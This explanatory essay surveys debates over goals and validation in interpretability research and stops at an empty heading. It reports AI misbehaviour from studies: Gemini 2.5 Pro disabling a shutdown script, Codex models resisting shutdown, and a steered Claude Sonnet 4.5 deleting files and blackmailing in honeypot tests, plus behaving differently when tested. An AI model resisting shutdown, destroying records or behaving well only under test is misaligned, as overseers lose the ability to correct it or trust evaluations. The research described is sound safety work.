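# Goals, audiences and validation in interpretability research

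## Why do researchers say interpretability needs clearer goals?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains or analyses how a model represents information and produces its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long chains of arithmetic using numbers (the weights) learned from data. Nobody writes a network's rules by hand or can simply read them from the weights after training. Researchers have built many tools for studying how models work, some under the older name "explainable AI" (XAI), which covers overlapping work. Since about 2025, a growing number of researchers have argued that hardly anyone uses the results, and that a paper should state what problem its explanation would help to solve.

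### Five methods, with an example of each

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. But the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map adds nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next.

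A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher feeds the model statements labelled true or false, records the activity, and trains the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new statements, the activity carries information about truth, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

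A circuit is a set of model components that researchers say carry out a particular computation together. Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for one in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". They traced the model's ability to predict the correct name to a group of attention heads, components that move information between word positions. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, some suppress the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name.

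A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active features, which people can then try to label. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in its model Claude. According to a summary of a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2025), such a feature is a pattern across a combination of neurons rather than a dedicated switch. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its internal activity. When Anthropic steered Claude by turning the bridge feature up, Claude began mentioning the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects.

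Circuits and SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour through its internal parts and the causal links between them. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say its purpose is to understand a network's computations in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. But a reader could accept every result in the examples above without learning what anyone should do differently.

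### A complaint about ten years old

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that people often see interpretability as doing little to change models, training practices, deployment decisions or policy. Their companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), says more bluntly that researchers publish hundreds of interpretability papers a year and that most of this work has led to nothing that anyone uses outside the field.

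This concern predates most interpretability methods. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the papers of the time and found that they used "interpretability" to mean different things. Some authors meant that a person could step through the whole model in reasonable time, some that each part had an intuitive meaning, and others any explanation produced after the fact, such as a saliency map or a similar past case. Their reasons for wanting interpretability varied just as much, and Lipton showed that even "trust", a common reason, is ambiguous. It can mean confidence that a model performs well, in which case sufficient accuracy provides it without interpretability. It can also mean confidence that the model will serve people's real aims in the conditions where they will use it, which a good test score doesn't establish.

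Lipton also argued that people ask for interpretations when the score that training optimises leaves out something they care about. One of his examples, from Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. The goal in this case is clear, to find out whether the model is safe to use for triage, and an explanation can be judged by whether it helps to answer that question. Lipton objected that few papers set out a question like that. He republished the essay in 2018 with a subtitle describing interpretability as "both important and slippery".

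Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, worried that the field had strayed from the needs of real problems. She proposed giving up on explaining opaque models and building models that people can understand directly. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questioned the demand for interpretability itself. People usually want an interpretation for another purpose, such as justifying a decision or showing that it doesn't discriminate, and she argued that they may have better ways to achieve those ends.

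By 2023 the doubt had spread among AI safety researchers. Stephen Casper (cited in Orgad et al.) argued from an engineer's point of view that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) wrote that most mechanistic interpretability researchers weren't trying to be useful yet. He added that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it.

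In July 2025 the complaint got an event of its own, the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025), at the machine-learning conference ICML. The organisers asked for practical applications, for tests on large models and in production, and for comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They also invited papers that questioned whether actionability should be a goal at all. The room seems to have had sympathy for that last position. One attendee's account, *is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), describes a closing panel at which someone asked how to make the work more interesting to neighbouring fields that don't find it useful. A panelist answered that anyone who didn't believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something", and the audience applauded. (Every panelist then admitted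 that the matter was more nuanced.)

The attendee thought the workshop had neglected another obstacle, the shortage of experts in fields where people might use explanations. Eric Wong, who gave the final invited talk, had worked with two experts in astronomy and three in healthcare, and the attendee doubted that anyone could develop new uses without such partners. A second Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) is scheduled for October 9, 2026, at COLM, a conference on language models.

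Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, calls the charge unfair and lists counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus devised a new attribution method and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. More recently, researchers discovered induction heads, components that pick up a sequence from earlier in a text and continue it. This led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer architecture behind most language models. Potts's broader argument is weaker. He counts any careful study of how networks behave as interpretability, including informal and ad hoc analysis, and on that definition every major advance in AI owes something to the field. This is a good defence of analysis in general, but it doesn't show whether probes or SAEs have been worth the effort.

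Potts concedes the point on safety. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing later-stage training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or traced the problem to a particular activation. Orgad and colleagues do list a safety example among interpretability's successes, Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internal activations during a safety audit, and they also cite induction heads. Nobody in this dispute denies that successes exist, but Orgad and colleagues say such successes make up a relatively small fraction of the literature, and a list of good examples can't refute a claim about proportions.

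### What "actionable" means

According to Orgad and colleagues, work that aims to explain or analyse an AI model is actionable if it produces insights about the model "that inform or guide *actions* toward non-interpretability objectives". An insight is a finding about how the model represents or processes inputs, an explanation of an internal mechanism, or a method that clarifies behaviour. An action is a decision that a human would not have made without the insight. Ideally, it leads to a concrete improvement, for instance in performance or safety.

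Because the objective must lie outside interpretability, a finding whose only use is to build a better SAE does not qualify. The words "would not have made otherwise" also rule out findings that did not change the decision. Suppose a probe reveals that a model discriminates against some loan applicants, and the developers retrain it. If an ordinary test of the model's outputs had already shown the same thing, the developers would have retrained it anyway, and under this definition the probe led to no action. Researchers can rarely show directly that a finding changed a decision, since nobody observes what the developers would have done without it. The closest practical substitute is to test whether a simpler method does the same job as well.

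In the older, narrower sense used in research on algorithmic recourse, an explanation is "actionable" if a person can work out from it what to change to get a different result next time, such as raising their income to get a loan. Orgad and colleagues also count explanations that help a developer repair the model itself.

They treat actionability as a matter of degree, along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely a paper states the action. It ranges from no proposal, or a remark that a finding "could inform safety research", to exact specifications with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence supports the action's usefulness, from an untested hypothesis to systematic evaluation with meaningful results outside interpretability.

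Orgad and colleagues place papers in three regions of this space. They rate Geva and colleagues (2021) low on both dimensions. That paper proposed that certain layers of a transformer work as a lookup store, in which one set of weights responds to patterns in the text and another pushes toward particular next words, but it gave no specific action to test. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) rates high on concreteness and low on validation. It studied the attention heads that fetch relevant passages from long texts in models trained on synthetic data, and Orgad and colleagues group it with other papers that propose ways to improve training or deployment without testing them. Meng and colleagues (2022) rates high on both. It used the lookup-store picture to find where a language model stores a fact and overwrite it, so that the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it measured whether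 the edit survived rephrasing and left other facts unchanged.

The editing method of Meng and colleagues drew on the account that Geva and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. A low position on both dimensions therefore doesn't mean a paper lacks value, and Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative for the field. They are concerned about how much work is low on both dimensions. According to the companion post, most existing work is.

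They describe no region for work that is well validated but vague, and it isn't obvious what would go in it. Under a strict reading of the definitions, almost nothing would, because validation is evidence that an action is useful, and nobody can test an action without first specifying it. The two dimensions are therefore not independent. A paper can be precise and untested, but testing requires some precision, so the space looks more like a triangle than a square.

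Some evidence suggests that explanations help without linking the benefit to a particular action. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explainable AI (XAI) methods. Of these, 44.1% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% said they had helped moderately, for tasks such as understanding data and debugging. Yet 44.1% also said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. This evidence is weak, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. People who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment in which people make better decisions with an explanation than without it, even if nobody can tell which part of it helped or how. Such a result would be useful, though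 another team would struggle to build on it.

### The incentive argument

Orgad and colleagues first attribute the gap to how research is rewarded. Reviewers can accept a paper for the novelty of its method alone, without asking for an application. Researchers who go on to show that a method fixes a real problem may be told that the result is "merely engineering". Because applications take time and earn little credit, fewer people attempt them.

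In most of machine learning, researchers test new methods on shared benchmarks. A new image classifier, for example, has to outperform earlier ones on the same test, and the tests have become harder, moving from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's photographs. Interpretability has no agreed equivalent. Researchers often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve", and a method can do well in that comparison but still perform worse than a well-written prompt. Orgad and colleagues argue that this creates a cycle in which researchers don't prioritise practical use, so their methods go without validation, and the few deployments yield little feedback that might change anyone's priorities.

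Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly argue that explainability researchers lack a measure of progress, in reply to the objection that the field could proceed by trial and error as deep learning did. Deep learning researchers found methods that worked long before they had a theory of them, but they could see predictive performance improve. Explainability researchers have no comparable measure, so more trial and error, they argue, will probably add to the confusion.

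This explanation is plausible and comes from people who know the field well, but they haven't tested it. Orgad and colleagues don't compare venues that reward applications with venues that don't, or research from before and after a change in reviewing standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of 617 recent XAI papers proposed a new method. That fits the explanation, but the figure could be just as high if researchers kept inventing methods because the old ones were poor.

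That points to another explanation, which is that many of the methods may not yet work well enough to be worth applying. Orgad and colleagues themselves cite some evidence for this from AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. They add that the methods require specialist knowledge, and that most need direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which companies often withhold for their most powerful models. If incentives are the main obstacle, useful applications should appear fairly soon after reviewers start asking for them. But if the main obstacle is weak methods, the same change would mostly produce negative results, which would be informative but wouldn't have the practical impact that Orgad and colleagues hope for. The two causes are hard to separate at present because researchers can't find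 out which methods are weak without proper comparisons.

### Where the two position papers differ

Both groups want authors to state a purpose and an audience, and both end with a checklist, but they disagree somewhat about what is missing. Orgad and colleagues think the main gap is evaluation criteria. Moshkovitz and colleagues think the more basic problem is that researchers haven't agreed on what an explanation is or what properties it should have, such as faithfulness (agreement between the explanation and what the model actually computes). They think researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. SAEs are one of their examples. Anyone who trains an SAE must choose how sparse its features should be, but nobody has formally stated how that choice affects what the features explain.

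The larger difference is in scope. Orgad and colleagues accept that not every project must lead to an action, but they want actionability to become a common criterion across interpretability research. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods whose explanations are claimed to be useful to stakeholders such as developers, domain experts or decision-makers. They exempt research that studies model internals primarily to understand deep learning scientifically.

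This exemption depends on the authors' goal, whatever technique they use. Moshkovitz and colleagues count both SAEs and mechanistic interpretability as XAI. Their critique applies to an SAE paper that offers its features to auditors as a tool, but not to a paper with the same SAE written as a study of how networks store concepts. That seems right in principle, since authors should have to test only the claims they make. But it also lets an author avoid the demand for evidence of usefulness by deleting a sentence from the introduction. Under the broader scope that Orgad and colleagues propose, the same paper would still be included, low on both dimensions, and a reader could see that nobody had yet proposed a use for it.

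## How is a broad aim turned into a testable goal?

No experiment could test an aim as broad as "make advanced AI safer", so a paper that states only that aim leaves no way to tell whether the work is succeeding. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives a procedure for turning such an aim into something measurable. The company's mechanistic interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, wrote it. The team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it was disappointed with its own and other people's progress, and now judges its work by whether it helps with particular tasks.

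### Theory of change, North Star and proxy task

The procedure starts with a theory of change, an account of how the work could lead to a desired outcome. The DeepMind team wants the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to go well. One theory of change is that developers will need to find out how aligned a future model is, meaning how reliably it acts as they intend, before they depend on it.

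The aim is still too broad to work on, so the next step is to pick one obstacle, such as the possibility that models behave better when they appear to be under test. The North Star, the real goal of the project, is then to stop models from acting differently when tested. Researchers can't study this directly in models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task they can measure: finding a current model that behaves differently under test and trying to suppress the difference.

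Before starting a proxy task, the Google DeepMind team asks whether success would convince them that they had made progress toward the North Star. If not, they need a different task. The team thinks it chose a poor proxy task in 2024, when it spent months reducing the error with which SAEs reproduce a model's activity. The error fell, but nobody could say what a lower error would make possible.

In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why the procedure needs both a task and a North Star. Researchers easily fool themselves, so they need an objective task to guard against false findings. They also need a North Star to avoid findings that are true but don't matter. Sam Marks had already argued in *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* that using an insight to solve a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that the insight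 is real. The DeepMind team credits him with a very similar idea, and added the North Star because solving a toy problem doesn't show that an insight is important.

The same steps lead to different tasks for different aims. These are the team's own examples:

| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task on current models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure how aligned future models are | Stop models acting differently under test | Suppress test-dependent behaviour in one current model |
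| Catch an AI that is scheming against its developers | Identify hidden goals in powerful models | Train a known goal into a model, then ask researchers who don't know it to find it |
| Catch an AI that is scheming against its developers | Detect deception | Detect a model's lies in natural settings, for instance about having faked tests |
| Improve how developers fine-tune models | Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model learning it, without changing the data |

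None of these tasks is a perfect stand-in. In one published version of the hidden-goal task, the researchers received a dataset with a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever document search. A real model with a hidden goal might not come with such documents. For the deception task, someone first has to establish that the natural examples are something like deception, and the team thinks it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples are found.

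If a project aims to understand something, its proxy task can be a prediction that might fail rather than a benchmark. For example, if a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with them. A paper that introduces a new method needs to compare it with simpler ones. That comparison matters less when a paper offers an explanation, but the explanation needs to lead to a prediction that wasn't obvious beforehand.

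### Which problems to pick, and which methods to try first

In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (July 2025), Marks suggests filtering problems by whether people can readily detect them from a model's behaviour. He expects standard machine learning techniques to address such problems better than interpretability. Anyone who can tell good outputs from bad ones can collect examples and train on them, as with the biased loan model in the previous section. Marks looks for interpretability's opportunities among "out-of-paradigm" problems, which don't suit the usual approach.

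The fine-tuning task in the table seems to fit that description. When every training example contains the misleading cue, a model that relies on the cue can score as well in training as one that doesn't, so the score can't distinguish them. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on this problem under the DeepMind team's supervision. They tried several methods that failed and changed datasets along the way. They eventually succeeded by fine-tuning the model while removing the parts of its activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

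The team also recommends what it calls method minimalism, which means starting with the methods that take the least effort, whether or not they use the model's internals. These include prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The advice applies even to a problem chosen because internals were expected to help, since that expectation is a guess and may be wrong.

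The team's own example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The model had to solve a series of maths problems in a computer terminal, where it was notified that the machine would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The North Star was to be able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining the model's internals.

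I think that was the right place to stop, though the evidence isn't airtight.

A more forceful order might also make a model comply even if it had some tendency to keep itself running. In follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clarified prompt, so the explanation that fitted Gemini may not apply to every model.

If the simple methods fail, Google DeepMind wants researchers to work out why before building anything new, and then to test the new method against the old ones on the same task. Complicated methods are welcome if they perform better. But every added component can introduce bugs, and people may not use a complicated method at all on the largest models, where experiments are slow and expensive.

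### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

The team's main example is work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in "honeypots", invented scenarios that give it a chance to act unethically. In one, the model is an assistant at a company that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and an upcoming compliance scan could expose the model's part in it. A maintenance window would let the model delete the files without leaving a record.

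Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a set of 100 such prompts, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did. But in more than 80% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 also remarked that the scenario looked like a test.

The researchers wanted to know what the model would do if it didn't treat the scenario as a test. They collected 14 directions in its internal activity that might represent this awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, they ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario." and on "The following is a real scenario.", recorded the activity h at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each, and subtracted:

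v = h(fictional) − h(real)

They then reran the honeypots, replacing the model's activity h with h − αv at every token, where α sets how much of v is subtracted. α has to be large enough to have an effect but small enough that the output still makes sense.

Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and with some of them it also began to take misaligned actions. The rate of these actions peaked at 8–9%, while most directions gave 1–5% or none. In the scenario with the students, the unsteered model refused to touch the files. With one of the prompt-pair directions subtracted, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

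The figures in Google DeepMind's account, 0% and roughly 8%, match Anthropic's. But the 8% is the highest result from 14 attempts, and it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test. The true rate could be lower if the directions carry something besides awareness of tests, or if steering makes the model reason worse. It could be higher if the subtraction leaves some of that awareness in place.

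Anthropic tested one of the more mundane explanations, that any sufficiently strong steering makes a model misbehave. Subtracting ten random SAE features, at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions. This control is less convincing for the prompt-pair directions, because Anthropic didn't standardise their size, and according to the DeepMind team, the best result came from one of these directions.

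The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts that invite the model to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test every time and never misbehaved. With steering, it misbehaved on one or a few of the 50, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved on more than 40%. On a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, whatever the researchers subtracted. Anthropic took these results as evidence that the model's good behaviour was partly genuine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar view because scores had also improved in situations where the model lacked the context to know that it was in a test.

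The DeepMind team therefore goes too far in saying that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment. The case also doesn't show that a model behaved well in order to pass. Anthropic points out that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, since noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

The case gives method minimalism some support. Two short sentences and a subtraction did at least as well as SAE features, which the field had spent years working on. But in a separate set of simulated conversations, an SAE feature was among the directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour, so the evidence supports little more than "at least as well".

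It's harder to say which decision the result changed. Anthropic concluded that the model was very likely among the most trustworthy yet released, and that the field needed more realistic tests. The model's frequent remarks about being tested had already suggested that better tests were needed.

### Projects that start from curiosity

According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's group got this result after someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward treating a scenario as real. The model blackmailed more. Google DeepMind calls projects like this exploratory, meaning that researchers follow their curiosity and use a proxy task at the end as a check. In a focused project, they choose the proxy task first and use it to guide their decisions.

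To keep exploration from going on for months without result, the team recommends starting in a setting where discoveries are likely to matter, such as the reasoning of current models or bad behaviour in deployed ones. It excludes toy models and very small language models because researchers may end up studying quirks that don't generalise. Bau Lab, which teaches a course on interpretability projects, tells students to look for a model that shows the behaviour, is small enough to study and reveals something when they look inside. It warns that many projects fail on the last point. Someone with little computing power may not be able to follow both pieces of advice.

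The DeepMind team then sets a time limit, aiming for two weeks, and pauses at least every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, the researchers look for an objective task on which their insight makes a difference, ideally after talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the limit once. Nanda sees this as a way to find out quickly when a direction has failed, since most do.

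One project the team supervised compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The researchers measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each point in a text. The large differences came mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to correct itself. When the base model continued from the word "Wait", it corrected itself fairly well. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at recognizing when to do it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers devised this test only after forming their hypothesis, which the team allows, but it was still a real test because the hybrid could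 have failed.

Google DeepMind also wants the final check to use evidence from outside interpretability, such as a change in the model's behaviour. For example, an SAE feature that appears to represent evaluation awareness is weaker evidence than a finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail. Lindsey agrees that objective tasks are useful at the end of a project but finds them little help before then. One project he supervised ran for a month or two without a clear goal before it produced a finding. The DeepMind team thinks his group can work this way because it gets early access to new models and has unusually good judgement.

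### Turning "human-understandable concepts" into a claim

Moshkovitz and colleagues want authors to define precisely what they are explaining and to whom, and to make a claim that some experiment could refute. Their example of failure is a paper that sets out to extract "human-understandable concepts" from a model without defining a concept. Any feature that someone can name would then count as a concept, so nothing could prove the paper wrong. Counterfactual explanations are easier to test because they identify the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's prediction, and anyone can check whether a proposed change alters it.

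Another project that the DeepMind team supervised suggests how to rewrite the vague aim. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucination when they came across features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew facts about the person or thing in a question. Steering with these features made the model invent answers when it would have said "I don't know", or the reverse. A refutable version of the aim, with invented thresholds, might read:

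> In this model, one SAE feature, chosen without reference to refusals, separates names the model can give correct facts about from names it can't, with at least 90% accuracy on names from a new source. On questions about unknown people, steering with this feature raises the share of invented answers by at least 30 percentage points more than steering with a random feature of the same size. Steering with the chosen feature lowers accuracy on unrelated questions by less than two points.

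Every part of this can fail. The accuracy might collapse on new names, a random feature might work equally well, or the steering might damage the model overall. The condition on how to choose the feature is needed because, as the DeepMind team notes, there are many ways to find a vector that disrupts "I don't know" answers without learning anything about what the model represents.

The rewritten claim no longer includes the word "understandable". Keeping it would require a test with people, such as whether readers who see only the feature's label can predict which new names will activate it. Anyone who wants to reduce hallucination would still need to compare the feature with a prompt that tells the model to admit ignorance. The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original aim, but another group could check it.

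### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

A precise claim can still be about the wrong task. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives strategically.

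The honeypots in the Sonnet 4.5 case were themselves a proxy for behaviour in real use, and the score became perfect just as the test became less informative. This can happen even if nobody deliberately optimises for the test. Anthropic found that the model's internal representations of test awareness grew stronger over the later stages of training. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic says it chose not to report full results from one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The suite consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, the model's outputs often included remarks that it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations. That seems a good way to stop relying on a proxy, but the problem was easy to spot because it was visible in the model's outputs.

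The DeepMind team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy by asking how it could diverge from what they care about and testing on different data, and that they change the task if it no longer tracks the North Star. This advice is sensible but loose, because the team doesn't specify who should look for the flaws, how often, or what result should make a group give up a task it has spent months on.

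A commenter on the post questioned whether problems in current models are good proxies, because future models will be harder to evaluate, more aware of their situation and perhaps actively deceptive. For example, prefilling works very well for extracting secrets from current models. A researcher writes the opening of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The commenter expects this to work less well as models become more capable. On this view, a better proxy is a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately give a particular trait, in this case awareness of prefilling.

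One of the post's authors replied that model organisms are fine for testing a single trait that researchers expect to see in future, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would produce findings that generalise. The author preferred a good example in a real model, such as Sonnet 4.5. The commenter accepted the point about exploration but still wanted work on methods to rely more on model organisms. Neither could settle the disagreement with evidence, because it was about models that don't exist yet.

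The simplest check is to tune one number and report a different one. As the DeepMind team describes the Sonnet 4.5 work, researchers should adjust the steering to lower test awareness, not to raise the misalignment rate, because a rate that someone has pushed upward no longer measures what they wanted to know. But Anthropic says it tuned the steering strengths ad hoc to "maximize observable effects" without garbling the output. If those effects included misaligned actions, the 8% misalignment rate is partly a product of the tuning.

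It also helps to hold back another test, from a different source, that nobody tunes on, and check whether gains on the proxy carry over to it. Model organisms can also help by supplying a known right answer. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training several that act differently under evaluation. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a test, so they can check whether steering restores that behaviour.

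When explanations are meant for people to use, Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating an automatic score as a hypothesis and testing whether explanations with better scores help people do the task better. A group would need to repeat the test whenever the model, the users or the task changed. It could also write down at the start which result would make it abandon the score, and ask someone outside the project to look for that result.

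Sometimes there is no decent proxy task. For example, future models may reason in vectors instead of words, and the DeepMind team considers it extremely important to detect deception in that reasoning. But the team is so unsure what such models will look like that it thinks the work should usually wait. Another commenter would let researchers go ahead without a proxy task if they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worth doing. The reply was that this seemed reasonable, but a high bar.

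## Who will use the result, and for what?

A proxy task can show that a finding works, but somebody still has to act on it, and that person may know nothing about neural networks. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability work becomes more actionable when a paper says who its audience is and which decisions it should support. They list five audiences:

| Audience | Example of an action | Output they need |
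| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
| Deployment engineers, who build a model into a product | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts, such as clinicians | Check the model's reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations in terms of features from their field |
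| End users | Trust or override an output; adjust the model's behaviour | Reasons in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

They also sort actions by what the action changes. Some change the model's output, and developers take most of these. For example, Agia and colleagues (2025) used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour, to find demonstrations that were harming a robot's learning. They got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original training data.

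Other actions change how a model is deployed and used, but not the model itself. For example, people may override some of its answers or pass doubtful ones to a stronger system. Orgad and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who matched GPT-4's performance at up to 98% lower cost by routing questions according to uncertainty. That figure measures how much routing can save rather than how much interpretability adds, because a router can also estimate uncertainty without looking inside the model.

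The slowest actions affect how people build and govern later systems, or what people learn from AI systems. For example, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and grandmasters can learn these concepts.

In this scheme, an action is a human decision, which fits automatic routing a little awkwardly. An engineer decides once to install the router and chooses a threshold. After that, only software uses the score, and nobody decides about individual answers.

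The rows of the table also overlap. A clinician is a domain expert in the table but an end user in the paper's discussion of deployment. No row clearly covers the person a decision is about, such as a patient or a rejected loan applicant.

### Separating what people know from what they need

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) criticises earlier schemes of this kind for combining what a person knows with what they need. If "developer" means someone who both understands machine learning and wants to debug a model, the scheme has no category for someone who wants to debug a model but doesn't understand machine learning.

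One framework describes what people know separately from what they need. Their knowledge can be formal (theory, mostly learned through education), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting, which gives nine combinations. A loan applicant may have no formal knowledge of machine learning but know from experience how hard it is to find work with a criminal record.

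Needs come in three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, which no single method could achieve. Below them are seven objectives:

- debug or improve a model
- comply with standards
- decide how to use an output
- justify a decision
- find out how one's data is used
- learn about a subject
- contest a decision

The bottom level consists of five concrete tasks, such as judging how reliable one prediction is. The same task can serve different objectives. A doctor might judge a prediction's reliability to decide whether to follow the prediction, and a patient might do so to challenge the resulting treatment.

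The five-audience table's clearest omission is contesting a decision. Its end user can "trust or override" an output, but a rejected loan applicant can't override anything. The applicant needs evidence that the decision was wrong or unfair, as may a lawyer or activist. The second scheme also includes people outside the company who find errors. Suresh and colleagues point out that people on the ground are often better placed to notice a mistake than developers, who usually don't suffer its consequences.

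The researchers tried the scheme on 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users. Debugging and justifying decisions each came up in 21 papers, contesting a decision in seven, and finding out how one's data is used in six. Papers on the last two objectives mostly argued for them on legal grounds and didn't develop methods. The counts probably overstate how often interpretability papers consider users, since they excluded papers that introduced a method without discussing its users.

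Nine kinds of knowledge and seven objectives give 63 combinations, too many to work through when writing a methods paper. The table of five audiences is less detailed but easier to use. A sensible compromise would be to start from a row of the table and then state what that audience already knows and wants to do.

### What researchers in other fields choose

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, distinguish four purposes for explaining a language model: algorithmic (building better models), business (making decisions, obeying the law and keeping customers' trust), social (fairness and safety) and scientific. The scientific purpose includes the work of researchers who use models to study people. For example, Lissak and colleagues (2024) interpreted a model's representations of Facebook posts and identified boredom as a new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. This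 finding about people could be useful even if nobody ever changed the model.

To see which methods different fields use, Calderon and Reichart retrieved 14,676 papers and had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, pick out the 2,009 relevant ones and label their methods. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and found over 90% of the labels correct for each property. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, mechanistic interpretability accounted for 15.2% of those in natural language processing (NLP) and 2.6% of those in other fields. In the other fields, 48.7% of the papers relied on explanations the model wrote itself. These are easy to obtain, but Calderon and Reichart warn that they may not be faithful.

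Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about what happens inside them. The counts fit that conclusion, but they could also mean that people use whatever has good software. Calderon and Reichart say that many researchers choose popular methods for the "wrong reason", because they know them and the code is well documented. In neuroscience, however, probing accounts for 64% of papers, because neuroscientists want to compare a model's representations with brain activity. So people outside NLP seem willing to look inside a model when their question requires it.

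Still, these people all write research papers. Finding out what happens in a hospital or a bank requires asking the people who work there.

### What field studies found

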